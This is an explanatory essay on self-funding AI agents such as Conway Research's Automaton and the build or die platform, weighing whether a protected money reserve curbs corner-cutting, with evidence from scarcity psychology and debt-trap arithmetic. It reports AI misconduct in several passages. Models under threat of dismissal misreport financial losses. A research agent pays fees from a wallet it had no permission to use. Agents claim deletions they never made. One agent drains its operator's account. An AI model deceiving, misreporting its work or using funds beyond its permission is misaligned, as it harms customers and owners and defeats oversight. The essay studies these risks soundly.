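# Slack, reserves and budget rules for self-funding AI agents

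## Self-funding agents and the argument for giving them slack

A self-funding agent is an AI agent that pays for its own computing out of what it earns and stops when its balance reaches zero. An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, in which the model reads the current situation, picks an action such as running code or sending an email, and sees the result. Each pass through the loop costs money, because servers charge rent and language model suppliers charge for running the model (called "inference") based on the text it reads and writes. The agent's owner normally pays these costs, but in early 2026 a few developers began having agents pay them instead.

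People who run short of money often manage what is left badly, and psychologists attribute this partly to a lack of slack, meaning resources beyond those needed for current commitments. If shortage also leads software agents to deceive or gamble, a reserve with spending rules might be a cheap safety measure. But it might also remove the pressure that makes them do useful work.

### The Automaton

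The most literal version of the idea is Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source template that anyone can use to start such an agent. Its developer, who goes by Sigil, announced it on 17 February 2026. On first start, the program creates a wallet on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, obtains access to paid computing and begins work on a founding instruction from its creator. It then repeats a cycle of thinking, acting and observing. At every turn, the model receives its credit balance along with its history. The agent has to sell something to keep buying servers and inference from Conway Cloud, a marketplace that takes payment in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) and requires no human account.

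The credit balance places the agent in one of four survival tiers. In the "normal" tier it runs on the strongest models available. In "low_compute" it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops tasks it counts as non-essential. In "critical" it keeps inference to a minimum and, according to the documentation, is "seeking any path to revenue". In "dead" the balance is zero and the program stops. No tier requires the agent to save before money runs short.

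Conway Research evidently foresaw the temptation this creates. Every automaton has three ranked laws that it cannot edit. The first forbids harm, deception and theft, and overrides survival. The second requires the agent to accept death rather than break the first. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, still found it somewhat concerning that the agents are designed to survive rather than to complete a task. He also reported an objection from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that agents of this kind lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI.

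Paying one's own bills is a narrower thing than independence. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that operators can still shut down the models and servers on which an agent with a wallet relies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) makes the same point about agents that have reached what it calls economic self-sustainment, and gives that stage an exact threshold. Over a chosen period, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

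E[R] ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + retries

The last term covers computing wasted on failed attempts. Read strictly, the definition excludes an agent that is still running on its starting deposit. A looser definition includes any agent that must earn money to keep running after its deposit runs out. This suits the question of slack better, because agents below break-even are the ones under pressure.

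### The record of "build or die"

Most of the public figures on such agents come from a platform called build or die. An owner chooses a goal and a model and pays a deposit, from which the platform deducts inference, computing and transaction fees. Build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) explains that agents can earn money by selling small web services at a price per call. An agent whose deposit hits zero can no longer run, but its owner has 24 hours to top it up. If the owner doesn't, the platform releases the machine and leaves the agent's profile online as a memorial.

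The platform's maker counted 23 agents, 13 of them dead, when launching it on Product Hunt's *build or die* page. By mid-May 2026 the memorial page, build or die's *The Graveyard*, listed 66 dead agents. The entries do not support the heading's implication that all of them ran out of money. Of the twenty agents on the first page, six are labelled "budget exhausted" and five "user killed", which means that the owner ended the run. The other nine have no label. All nine stopped before the end of March, while every labelled case dates from 21 April or later, so the site probably began recording causes in between. The first page therefore shows only that six of the eleven agents with a known cause ran out of money.

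These agents earned very little, and nearly everything they spent came from their owners. In April 2026 the eight highest-spending agents had together spent $51.73 over 3,268 wake cycles. The six paid services on the same page had received 119 calls at one cent each, or $1.19. By early June, build or die's *Live Bots* page showed 14 running agents and 324 calls, mostly at a cent. According to the agents' own posts, many of these calls came from other agents on the platform. One agent that the site singles out, which had instructions to dominate the leaderboard, had received 49 paid calls after 26 days. The first season has since gone offline, according to build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*.

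### Two arrangements that resemble self-funding

Many agents have a budget they don't have to earn. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, lets developers set a maximum cost, number of tokens (the units of text for which model suppliers charge) or running time for an agent, and the run stops when it reaches the first of these limits. Such an agent can economize, but it cannot pay to extend its run. An agent that handles money is not necessarily self-funding either. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as one that holds assets and makes payments without a human approving each one. An agent could meet that definition and move large sums while someone else pays for its computing.

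Other agents are told that poor results will lead to their termination or replacement. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested four language models in the role of a company's financial manager, who reads the accounts and reports the year's profit to the board. The researchers warned the models that consecutive losses would lead to dismissal. The company made money in 2020 and 2021 and lost it in the next three years. All four models reported the profits correctly, which showed that they could do the sums, but the researchers found deceptive reporting in the loss years. The manager had no balance of its own, so a reserve could not have given it more time. An experiment like this bears on the fear of replacement, and only indirectly on shortage of money.

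### Corner-cutting

Corner-cutting here means deceiving others, taking reckless risks or skipping owed work to save or gain money. The false accounts in *Survive at All Costs* are an example of deception, although the manager stood to lose its job, not its funds. The agent in *I deployed an AI agent to chase a 5,000 bounty*, a post on a forum for small software businesses, is an example of recklessness. It used 194 credits pursuing the bounty and earned nothing. One reader attributed most of the failure to the builder setting no guardrails.

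Neglect is harder to see from outside, because an agent can report work that it has not done. *Agents of Chaos*, a study that probed agents for failures, describes some that reported deleting confidential information while the data remained accessible. Money played no part in that episode, so it illustrates neglect but not the effects of shortage. A self-funding agent might also neglect work because it is short of money. In its "low_compute" tier, the Automaton drops non-essential tasks, and a customer may have paid for one of them.

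### Balance, runway, reserve and spending cap

*ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency tied to the price of computing, writes the bookkeeping of such an agent in one line:

next balance = present balance + revenue − operating cost

Runway is how long the present balance lasts at the present rate of net spending. An agent that has $60, spends $5 a day and earns $3 a day has net spending of $2 a day and a runway of 30 days. If it loses all its customers, its runway immediately drops to 12 days, although its balance has not changed. If instead its operating costs double, it spends $10 a day and still earns $3, so its runway is less than nine days. *ClawCoin* makes the related point that the same sum buys different amounts of work as the cost of computing changes.

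On build or die, an agent's survival state depends on its runway: "stable" with at least three days left, "warning" below three and "critical" below one. Runway depends a good deal on the agent's choice of model. The platform estimates that a lightly active agent on a cheap model costs $3 to $15 a month, and a busy one on a top model $200 to $2,000. One early agent spent $11 a day and lasted less than a week.

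Suppose the agent with $60 needs $45 of it to finish jobs it has already accepted, so its slack is $15. It can still finish those jobs after a failed attempt that wastes $10, but wasting $20 would leave it only $40 for $45 of promised work. It would then have to find money quickly, let a customer down, or do part of a job and claim it is finished. A reserve, or buffer, is money set aside under a rule to provide slack. Here the operator might lock away the $15 and release it only to cover failed attempts, so that the agent cannot spend it on a new venture beforehand.

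A spending cap limits what the agent may spend in a period, whatever its balance. With a cap of $6 a day, a faulty loop that would have spent $20 in an afternoon stops at $6, and the reserve absorbs that smaller loss. A $60 balance then lasts at least ten days even with no income. The Heartbeat's *The Autonomy Budget Is The Architecture Constraint You Can't Defer Past Monday* (2026) describes an agent that ran up costs while probing an experimental computer network and wiped out its operator's account before anyone caught it.

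### The argument for slack

The case for giving self-funding agents a reserve rests on four premises.

1. Running short of money makes agents cut corners.
2. It does so by a mechanism that a reserve removes.
3. Someone can fund an adequate reserve and keep it intact.
4. Holding the reserve does not destroy useful incentives.

Most of the worry about the Automaton assumes that shortage leads to corner-cutting. COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that an agent in the "critical" tier, hunting for any revenue, is in exactly the situation where it may depart from its written laws. A somewhat similar incident happened at OpenAI. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that an internal research model, unable to get free tokens for testing a trading app, paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little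 real value, and the reported shortage affected one task without threatening the model's own operation.

A finding that agents in financial trouble behave no worse than others would be evidence against this premise. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a result of that kind, with no detectable link between trading agents' falling revenue and the misaligned messages they sent. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association, was 0.85 over three days and 1.39 over two. The interval around the three-day ratio runs from 0.28 to 2.45, so a large effect in either direction is still possible, and an agent with falling revenue may still have plenty of money. Data on agents with real money at stake are scarcer still, and almost nonexistent according to a funding proposal on Manifund that would give agents $10 each and let them run until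 it is gone.

If shortage does cause misconduct, whether a reserve helps depends on how shortage causes it. A reserve gives an agent that gambles because it has nothing left to lose a reason to stop, but it doesn't help an agent that lies because its instructions threaten it with replacement. The premise about mechanism would therefore be weaker if well-funded agents misbehaved as much as poor ones, or if a remedy unrelated to the balance was enough to prevent misconduct. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) offers a hint of the latter. Simulated sellers in the study faced rising platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. In a market that added warrants to seller reputations, deception was close to zero under the fees and the debt, though in the price war it was comparable to the level under reputation alone. The market's rules made the difference, since the sellers in debt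 were still in debt. A reserve might have helped as well, but the comparison does not test one.

The most practical difficulty is funding. An agent below break-even has no surplus to save, and the receipts on build or die came to cents. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an agent-written blog post by samiopenlife, describes life on an allowance of $30 a day. If such figures proved typical, an owner would have to supply the reserve, and the agent would not really be self-funding. The reserve must also be protected. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, could enforce a minimum balance. A rule in the agent's own code is weaker, since an automaton can rewrite everything except a few protected files. If agents routinely drained their reserves or talked their owners into releasing them, that would count against this premise even if the reserves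 were easy to fund.

The objection that slack weakens incentives comes from the people who built these systems. build or die calls the economic constraint "the entire product". Without it, the company argues, an agent drifts into endless re-checking and re-summarising, whereas one that must pay or die looks for the shortest path to revenue or output. The company also says its agents ship faster than the same model on a metered subscription, but gives no measurements. Its view would be supported by a trial in which agents with a reserve finished less useful work than agents without one, at the same total cost. It would also be supported by signs that agents spend carelessly because they expect someone to cover their losses, a problem economists call a soft budget constraint. Both designs could already create that expectation, because the Automaton's creator can add funds with a single command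 and an owner on build or die has a day to revive a stopped agent.

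## What slack is and what the psychology of scarcity shows

The idea that an agent short of money will behave badly is appealing largely because of research on people. In the best-known account, *Scarcity* (2013), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that having too little of something, such as money or time, changes how people think, which leads them into mistakes that keep them short. Some of the psychology has done poorly in later tests. They also make a simpler point about budgets with no margin, which would apply to software as well as people.

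### The suitcase

Mullainathan and Shafir compare a budget to a suitcase. In *Poverty and Civil Rights*, Shafir describes a traveller with a large case who packs the essentials, adds an umbrella and running shoes, and still has room left over, which is slack. A traveller with a small case stuffs socks into shoes, takes the umbrella out, and wonders whether to use the space for a sweater or a book.

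That room lets its owner avoid trade-offs. Someone with space to fill only has to decide whether they want another item, while someone with a full case must also decide what to remove. When Shafir and his colleagues asked people in Boston what they would think about before buying a television, poorer respondents were almost twice as likely as richer ones to mention what they would have to give up. In India the researchers found a similar gap for a blender, but none for a television, which was a large expense even for the richer households. People seem to think about trade-offs when an item is expensive relative to their budget.

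Slack also leaves room for error. A household with savings can repair a broken car by drawing on them or by skipping a weekend away. A household without savings may have to miss the rent or lose its phone service, and then pay late fees and a reconnection charge, so the same breakdown costs it more. Shafir cites a study of over 1,600 adults in Chicago in which access to an affordable $500 loan was associated with as large a reduction in hardship as a tripling of household income. The loan may not explain the whole association, because people who can get one probably differ from others in several ways, but the result suggests that a small sum available at the right moment can matter as much as a much larger income.

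### Tunnelling and the bandwidth tax

Mullainathan and Shafir add two claims about the mind to this argument about budgets. The first is that people facing a shortage tunnel, meaning that they attend to the pressing shortage and neglect everything else. Shafir compares this to an air traffic controller who concentrates on two planes about to collide and loses track of the others. For example, a family worried about this month's rent puts off buying health insurance, although one serious illness could use up everything it has.

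*Scarcity Is Not Always Bad* (Mullainathan and Shafir, 2013) acknowledges that the same concentration can be useful. It is why deadlines make people productive. But organisations can tunnel too. *Cut Your Company's Fat but Keep Some Slack*, which Mullainathan and Shafir adapted from their book for strategy+business, gives the example of Windows 2000. Microsoft shipped the software late and with 28,000 known bugs, so the team had to start on a patch immediately, with reports of new bugs about to arrive.

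The bandwidth tax is a general loss of mental capacity. "Bandwidth" covers both fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and executive control, the ability to direct one's attention and hold back impulses. According to the theory, money worries use up some of this capacity even while a person is doing something unrelated to money. Tunnelling should improve performance on whatever concerns the shortage and harm performance on the rest, whereas a bandwidth tax should harm both.

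### An operating room kept free

The book's main example of slack in an organisation is St. John's Regional Health Center in Springfield, Missouri. In 2002 surgeons had booked nearly all of its operating room time for planned operations. Emergencies, which made up about a fifth of the load, displaced planned operations or waited until the evening, and surgeons sometimes operated at 2 a.m. An outside adviser proposed leaving one room unbooked, which seemed perverse when the hospital was already short of rooms.

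Dempsey (2008), a former vice-president for surgery at the hospital, describes how the scheme worked. A group of trauma surgeons gave up their reserved time for a 30-day trial, on the promise that they would get it back if the trial failed. From November 2002, nobody could book the free room until 6 a.m. on the day of surgery. Surgeons ranked each unplanned case by urgency, from "next available room" to "within 24 hours", and the head of the department penalised them for ranking cases wrongly. The hospital aimed to have the room in use no more than 60% of the time.

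The scheme relies on the fact that a hospital can't predict any particular emergency but knows that some will come. With every room full, each emergency pushes back a planned operation, which pushes back another. A textbook model of a single room, in which cases arrive at random and vary randomly in length, shows how steeply delays grow. If the room is in use for a share ρ of the time, the average wait, counted in average-length operations, is

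wait = ρ / (1 − ρ)

At 60% use, a patient waits as long as one and a half operations take. At 90%, the wait is nine operations, and it grows without limit as use approaches 100%. Waits are shorter in a real hospital with many rooms, but they rise just as steeply near full use. The formula does not include how tired or distracted the surgeons are.

After the change, the need for operating rooms after 3 p.m. fell by 45%, and overtime in the surgery department eventually dropped from almost 6% to 2.3%. The increase in surgery is less certain. Mullainathan and Shafir write that the hospital handled 5.1% more surgical cases overall. Dempsey reports 5.1% growth only for the hours between 7 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., and some of that could be evening operations moved to the morning.

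Growth in later years would be better evidence of extra surgery. Mullainathan and Shafir put it at 7% and then 11%, and Dempsey puts it at 33% over five years. But the hospital later spread its planned admissions more evenly across the week, and the same hospital system completed a $25 million surgery centre in May 2004, according to Healthcare Design's *St. John's Health System Surgery Center SPRINGFIELD, MO* (2006). The free room probably reduced disruption a great deal, but with these other changes it is hard to say how many additional operations it made possible.

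### Telling slack from wealth, waste and padding

For an agent that lives on a balance of money, slack comes down to a subtraction:

slack = money available − money needed for current commitments

Slack differs from waste, although both can look like resources without a purpose. Mullainathan and Shafir describe an office assistant who always handles urgent requests promptly because he is not always busy. When the department has him serve two more people, his schedule fills up and urgent requests have to wait. His idle hours were slack because colleagues could use them when something went wrong, which they can't do with money already spent on something useless. Mullainathan and Shafir accept that companies often have a lot of waste. Some oil companies of the 1970s and early 1980s were worth less than the oil they owned, because investors expected executives to squander the proceeds. Investors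 bought bloated companies and loaded them with debt to discipline their managers. Performance improved, but many of the companies ended up close to bankruptcy, with managers who neglected everything except the immediate emergency.

Padding is extra money hidden in a budget request, whereas a reserve is money that the owner knows about. A manager who expects a project to cost $80 and asks for $100 has padded the request by $20. Accountants call this "budgetary slack". The $20 can cover a mishap, but the owner doesn't know it exists and so can't set a rule for when to use it. An AI agent that padded its requests would be deceiving its owner to gain money, which is already a form of corner-cutting.

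A spending cap doesn't create slack either. An agent with $100 and $100 of commitments has none, whether its cap is $5 or $50 a day. A tight cap can also temporarily prevent an agent from using the slack it has. If an agent has $40 to spare and a failed server costs $20 to replace, a cap of $6 a day prevents it from paying for the replacement that day.

The definition also separates slack from wealth. Suppose one agent holds $10,000 and needs all of it to finish work it has promised to customers, while another holds $60 and needs $20 for its promised work. The first agent is far richer but has no slack, and the second has $40 of slack. If each wastes $30 on a failed attempt, the second can still finish its promised work, but the first must find another $30 or leave some of its work undone.

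The richer agent may have more ways out, such as persuading a customer to accept a later delivery, but if the customer agrees and asks for nothing in return, the money was not strictly needed yet and the agent had some slack. It is harder to decide what counts as a commitment. Mullainathan and Shafir define scarcity by what people feel they need, so, as Shafir notes, even multimillionaires can experience it if their wants outgrow their means. He adds that giving up an expensive club membership is probably quite unlike being unable to pay the rent.

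For a software agent, the corresponding difference is between work it owes to others and its own plans. It is better to count only what the agent owes as commitments, including the computing needed to deliver it. If plans counted too, an agent could eliminate its slack by becoming more ambitious and then conclude that its reserve was too small. An agent that has set aside $10,000 for its own expansion therefore has a lot of slack, although it might not act as if it did. If an agent spends a customer's payment before finishing the job, it has less slack than its balance suggests because it still owes the work.

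### The shopping mall and the sugar-cane farmers

The best-known evidence for the bandwidth tax is *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), by Anandi Mani, Mullainathan, Shafir and Jiaying Zhao. In one set of experiments, shoppers at a New Jersey mall considered how they would handle everyday financial problems. In the "easy" version, a car repair cost $150 or their salary fell by 5%. In the "hard" version, the repair cost $1,500 or their salary fell by 15%. With these problems on their minds, the shoppers took two tests. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard measure of fluid intelligence in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The other measured executive control by requiring quick responses that often went against a first impulse.

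The researchers divided the shoppers at the median household income, about $70,000. Richer and poorer shoppers did equally well after the easy problems, but after the hard ones the poorer shoppers did much worse while the richer shoppers did as well as before. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) was between 0.88 and 0.94. Shafir says this is equivalent to 13 or 14 IQ points and larger than the effect of a night without sleep. Paying participants for correct answers did not help the poorer group.

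Rich and poor shoppers differ in education, health and much else, so Mani and colleagues also compared the same people at different times. Sugar-cane farmers in India receive most of their income once a year, at harvest, and are short of money in the months before it. The researchers tested 464 farmers in Tamil Nadu before and after harvest. On average, the farmers solved 4.35 of the Raven's puzzles before harvest and 5.45 after. They were also faster and made fewer mistakes on the executive control test after harvest.

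To check whether the farmers had improved because they were taking the tests a second time, the researchers held back 100 randomly chosen farmers and first tested them after harvest. These farmers also did better than the pre-harvest group. Farmers who had finished their harvest but not yet been paid had results similar to those from before harvest, which suggests that money mattered more than the end of the farm work. The harvest study is stronger evidence than the mall experiment because it concerns a real change in people's finances.

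### The replication record

Attempts to repeat this research began with *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, a 2012 paper in which Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir reported five experiments with games. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated one of the five, along with 20 other social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. In the original, people who had few guesses in a word game did worse on a later attention test than people who had many. Camerer and colleagues did not find this effect, nor did they reproduce the results of seven of the other experiments.

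Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir then repeated all five of their experiments with much larger samples and published the results in 2019. The effect on the attention test did not replicate, but people with small budgets still borrowed more than people with large ones. In 2021 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues published their repeats of twenty studies on the psychology of scarcity, chosen from papers that cited the 2012 work. Some effects replicated strongly and others not at all, and the team declined to sum up such a mixed field in a single success rate.

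In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, a reanalysis from September 2026, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan accept the behaviour that Shah and his colleagues observed but dispute their explanation. They say that most of the direct evidence for tunnelling comes from the 2012 paper. In its central experiment, players fired blueberries at targets on a screen. "Rich" players had 15 shots per level and "poor" players had three. Among players who could not borrow, the poor took longer to aim and earned 2.31 points per shot, against 1.67 for the rich. Shah and his colleagues took this as evidence that scarcity had made the poor focus.

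But the targets disappeared when hit, so later shots on a level earned less for rich and poor players alike, and only the rich had more than three shots. When tho Pesch and colleagues compared the first three shots, which both groups could take, they found no significant difference. The poor earned 2.80 points on the first shot of a level and the rich 2.91. The 2012 sample was too small to rule out a real difference, but the 2019 data were enough to show no meaningful one.

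They also ran a new version of the game that gave rich and poor players the same number of chances to trade shots for insurance against a later loss of points. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, poor players should have bought less of the insurance that was worth the shots they gave up. Of eight such policies, the poor bought 4.74 on average and the rich 4.92. The poor were also less likely than the rich to buy the two policies that weren't worth the shots. A defender of tunnelling could reply that insuring against a loss of points is part of managing a shortage and so falls inside the tunnel. The reply is hard to refute because the theory doesn't specify in advance what falls inside. This is a weakness, since the theory can then explain good and bad decisions equally well.

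Larger studies have tested the bandwidth tax. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor* (Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi, 2025) analysed results from 4,280 adults in Hungary, using a method fixed in advance. Participants wrote down what came to mind when they read either money-related phrases, such as "unpaid bills" or "original Rolex", or neutral ones. They then did a task that detects brief lapses of attention. If reminders of scarcity impair the attention of the poor in particular, the money-related phrases should have harmed poorer participants' performance more. The estimated difference was a Cohen's d of 0.015, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

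This result is precise, but the prompt was rather gentle. The phrases made people think about scarcity but did not make them worry about money, and most participants had been to university. Other results are mixed. Szecsi and colleagues cite an analysis of school tests in several countries, in which pupils at schools in poorer areas did worse when more of the questions mentioned money, and a Chinese experiment in which poorer students performed better when reminded of scarcity. A review by two of the same authors screened 52,162 articles, found 13 relevant experiments, and estimated an average effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16 and large differences between studies.

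*Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* reports mixed results from an experiment in rural China. In Yunnan province, thoughts of urgent expenses lowered Raven's scores from 61.5% to 54.6%. In Shaanxi province, the scores were 58.4% with small expenses in mind and 60.2% with large ones. Income did not significantly change the effect in either province, although the theory predicts a larger effect on poorer people.

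In almost all of these tests, researchers reminded people of scarcity but didn't change their actual finances, so the results are stronger evidence against the mall experiment than against the study of sugar-cane farmers. Some other research on real losses agrees with the sugar-cane study. For example, *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* cites a study of Brazilian farmers in which a fall in income predicted poorer attention and impulse control. A real shortage of money may well impair people's thinking, but reading about a car repair now seems unlikely to have an effect as large as 13 IQ points.

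### Scarcity and cheating

A distracted person might make more mistakes without becoming less honest. Two teams have tested honesty directly with farmers whose income depends on the harvest. In *The Effects of Scarcity on Cheating and In-Group Favoritism* (2019), Billur Aksoy and Marco Palma worked with coffee farmers in a village in Guatemala. The farmers rolled a die in private and were paid according to the result they reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether a particular farmer had lied, but they could compare the group's reports with what honest rolls would produce. The farmers cheated for their own benefit at similar rates when they were short of money and when they had plenty.

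Suparee Boonmanunt, Agne Kajackaite and Stephan Meier studied rice farmers in Thailand in *Does Poverty Negate the Impact of Social Norms on Cheating?* (2020). They too found that farmers did not cheat more before harvest than after it. They also reminded some farmers of the social norm against cheating. The reminder reduced cheating after harvest, when farmers had money, but not before it.

These are the most relevant human studies for the claim that shortage leads to corner-cutting, and neither supports it in its simple form. They are an imperfect comparison for agents, because the farmers expected their lean season, had lived through many others, and could not have ended it with a few extra coins from a dice game. An agent that can stay in operation by sending one false invoice has much more to gain. If the Thai result held for software, instructions to be honest would have the least effect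 on agents that were short of money. The Automaton relies on written laws to restrain its agents when they are in that position.

### What carries over to a software agent

The bandwidth tax depends on human attention and stress. A person who can't pay the rent keeps worrying about it while doing other things. Between calls, a language model carries over only the text that its program supplies. The Automaton's program includes the credit balance in that text at every turn, so a low balance could still influence the model's choices. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether it does, because results from worried shoppers are a poor guide.

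Designers can still build similar effects into an agent by accident. When credits run low, the Automaton switches to a cheaper model, which reduces its reasoning ability much as money worries are supposed to reduce a person's. It also neglects non-essential tasks, which resembles tunnelling. Neither change involves stress, and a developer could prevent both by rewriting the rules for the tiers.

The value of slack doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose an agent faces a 10% chance each day of a failed attempt that wastes $10, and has no spare income for ten days. With no slack, a single failure leaves it short of its commitments, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With $10 of slack, it falls short only if two or more attempts fail, which has a 26% chance. With $20, the chance of falling short is 7%. These probabilities are the same for a person, a company or a program,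 even one that makes no errors of judgement.

Shortage also changes how often an agent has to make a difficult choice. In the blueberry game, among players who were allowed to borrow shots, the poor had to decide whether to borrow on 45% of levels and the rich on 2%. The poor borrowed in 69% of those cases and the rich in all of them, but the poor still borrowed far more overall because they ran out of shots so much more often. A self-funding agent could likewise deceive more customers than a well-funded one without being any more inclined to lie, because it more often has a failure to hide.

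At that point the agent could admit the failure and refund the customer, or it could hand over half the work and call it finished. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine which it will do. But a refund also costs money, and an agent with no slack may already have spent the customer's payment on the failed attempt.

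## Debt traps and present bias

An agent that has spent a customer's payment on a failed attempt is in debt, even though nobody agreed to lend it money. Debt can make a brief shortage permanent, which is a reason to hold a reserve. A reserve may also discourage an agent from running up debts, depending on why the agent does it. If the agent expects to be shut down before a cost comes due, it has a reason to ignore that cost, and a reserve can remove that reason. But an agent that gives too much weight to the present would run up debts even with a reserve.

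### Borrowing shots and seconds

In their 2012 experiments on scarcity, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir gave each player a budget of shots or seconds in equal instalments, one per round. Players could save whatever they didn't use. Some had to move on when an instalment ran out, while others could borrow from the rest of their budget. In the blueberry game, each borrowed shot used up two later ones.

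Poor players had 30 shots in all, or three per level. A player who borrows one shot on every level fires four shots but uses up five from the budget. The budget then lasts six levels and yields 24 shots instead of 30. The player also misses four levels where the first shots would have had a full set of targets.

Poor players borrowed 24% of their budget, and rich players borrowed 2%. Poor players without credit scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for poor players, and those with credit scored 0.55 below it. Credit made little difference to rich players, who scored 0.12 standard deviations below their group's average without it and 0.10 above with it.

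In a trivia game, players guessed popular answers to survey questions. Poor players had 15 seconds per question and rich players had 50. Poor players scored 0.60 with no credit, 0.08 with interest-free credit and −0.48 when they had to repay two seconds for each one borrowed. Even interest-free credit hurt them, probably because the easy answers come first. A player who borrows ten seconds to search for one more obscure answer loses ten seconds that would have produced obvious answers to another question. An agent makes much the same mistake when it pays for a fifth attempt at one job with money meant for the next.

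In another version, borrowing immediately reduced the instalments for later rounds, so players could see the effect of their debt. Poor players still borrowed 27% of their budget, compared with 3% for rich players. Poor players' instalments shrank by an average of 13% of the original size each round, and as this happened they borrowed more relative to what they had left.

When Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated their games in *An exercise in self-replication*, players still over-borrowed, but the researchers could no longer link this to how long a player spent aiming, so the cause remains open. The games do show that people with small budgets can do better when they can't borrow. This would be odd if they chose well, because a careful player could always decline the loan.

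### When a debt can no longer be repaid

A debt trap is a state in which the cost of past borrowing exceeds the surplus available to repay it. Suppose an agent has $12 left in each period after paying its operating costs, and a lender charges 15% per period. If the whole surplus goes to the lender, then

next debt = 1.15 × present debt − 12

At a debt of $80, the interest is exactly $12, so the debt never changes. Below $80 the agent pays off a little more each period, and above $80 the debt grows without end. In general,

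critical debt = surplus per period / interest rate

Now suppose a faulty loop runs up a bill of $100 overnight. The agent uses whatever reserve it has and borrows the rest.

| Reserve | Loan | What happens to the debt | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | Reaches $161 after ten periods and keeps growing | Never repaid |
| $20 | $80 | Stays at $80 | Never repaid |
| $21 | $79 | Gone after 32 periods | $376 |
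| $30 | $70 | Gone after 15 periods | $179 |
| $50 | $50 | Gone after 8 periods | $84 |

An agent with no reserve never recovers from the shock, while one with $21 eventually does. To escape the trap, an agent needs a reserve larger than the shock minus the critical debt, which here is $100 − $80 = $20. The agent with $21 still repays $376 on a $79 loan and can't save anything for 32 periods. After ten of those periods it still owes $76, so a second shock of $5 would push it into the trap. Starting with $30 would have cut its repayments by almost $200.

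The critical debt can also fall while the agent is repaying. An agent that switches to a cheaper model to save money, as the Automaton does, may do worse work and lose customers. If its surplus fell from $12 to $9 as a result, the critical debt would drop from $80 to $60, and a $70 loan that it could have repaid in 15 periods would grow forever. The critical debt would also drop to $60 if the surplus stayed at $12 but the lender noticed the danger and raised the rate to 20%.

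The calculation assumes that someone keeps lending. A real lender would probably stop eventually, and a self-funding agent that could no longer pay for its computing would shut down with the debt unpaid.

### Debts without a lender

An agent can run up debts without ever taking out a loan:

- It can pay a supplier late. It then owes the bill, any late fee, and perhaps the cost of moving its work to another server if the supplier cuts it off.
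- It can spend a customer's advance payment on something else. It then owes the computing needed to fulfil the order.
- It can postpone a refund. It then owes the refund and has to pay for the inference used to answer complaints.
- It can skip a check on its own work. It then owes the cost of repairing any fault that the check would have caught.

These debts also carry interest, though the rate is unstated. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches a fault in one job out of 20, and a fault that reaches the customer costs $30 to fix. Skipping the check saves $1 now and costs an average of $1.50 later, which is 50% interest.

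An agent can easily overlook work it owes because the debt doesn't reduce its balance. Advance payments even increase the balance, so an agent that has been paid in advance for five orders and has started none of them looks richer than before. An agent that sees its balance at every turn should also see a list of what it owes.

An agent that quietly delays an order a customer has paid for is borrowing from that customer, who doesn't know it and so can't refuse or ask for security as a bank could. An agent can also use new customers' payments to finish old customers' orders. This works while orders keep growing, but when they slow down, several customers may lose their money at once.

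### Rescuing a debtor once

Experience with people suggests that a single rescue may not be enough, although the arithmetic above implies that it would be. Once an owner had paid off the $100, the agent would regain its $12 surplus and save $108 over nine periods, enough to absorb another shock of the same size.

For *Debt Traps?* (2019), Dean Karlan, Sendhil Mullainathan and Benjamin Roth paid off the high-interest debts that market vendors in India and the Philippines owed to moneylenders. Most of the vendors were in debt again within six weeks. One to two years later, they were borrowing at the same rate as vendors who had received no such help.

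The vendors may have gone back to the moneylender because they were out of debt but had no savings to cover the next bad week. In that case the rescue should have included a reserve. Or they may have borrowed for reasons the rescue did not change, such as a habit of spending what they had, and might have spent a reserve as well. Either explanation is a reason for an agent's owner not to rely on paying off debts alone.

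A study in Singapore found more benefit, but it measured something different. *Reducing debt improves psychological functioning and changes decision-making in the poor* (Ong, Theseira and Ng, 2019) followed 196 people whose households received up to S$5,000 of debt relief from a charity, about three months' income. The debts, such as rent, utility and phone bills, had gone unpaid for at least six months, according to the university's own account, *Debt reduction improves psychological and cognitive function, enabling better decision-making* (NUS, 2019). The researchers surveyed people before the relief and three months after it.

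For the same amount of money, the charity cleared more separate debts for some people than for others. Each additional debt cleared improved performance on cognitive tests by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also made people 11% less likely to show anxiety and 10% less likely to show present bias. The amount of relief had no effect on anxiety or decision-making. Ong and colleagues conclude that each separate debt takes up some of a person's attention. According to NUS, they suggest that merging debts could be cheaper and more effective than paying them off.

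The study is fairly small, and everyone in it received debt relief, so the results depend on comparing people who had different numbers of debts to clear. It also measured how people thought and made choices, whereas the vendor experiment measured whether vendors stayed out of debt. People could think more clearly three months after relief and still have new debts after a year.

Each open debt can add reminders and complaints that a language model must read, and reading them costs money, even though the model doesn't worry about its debts between calls. Merging ten small debts into one could therefore save an agent money by reducing the number of these messages.

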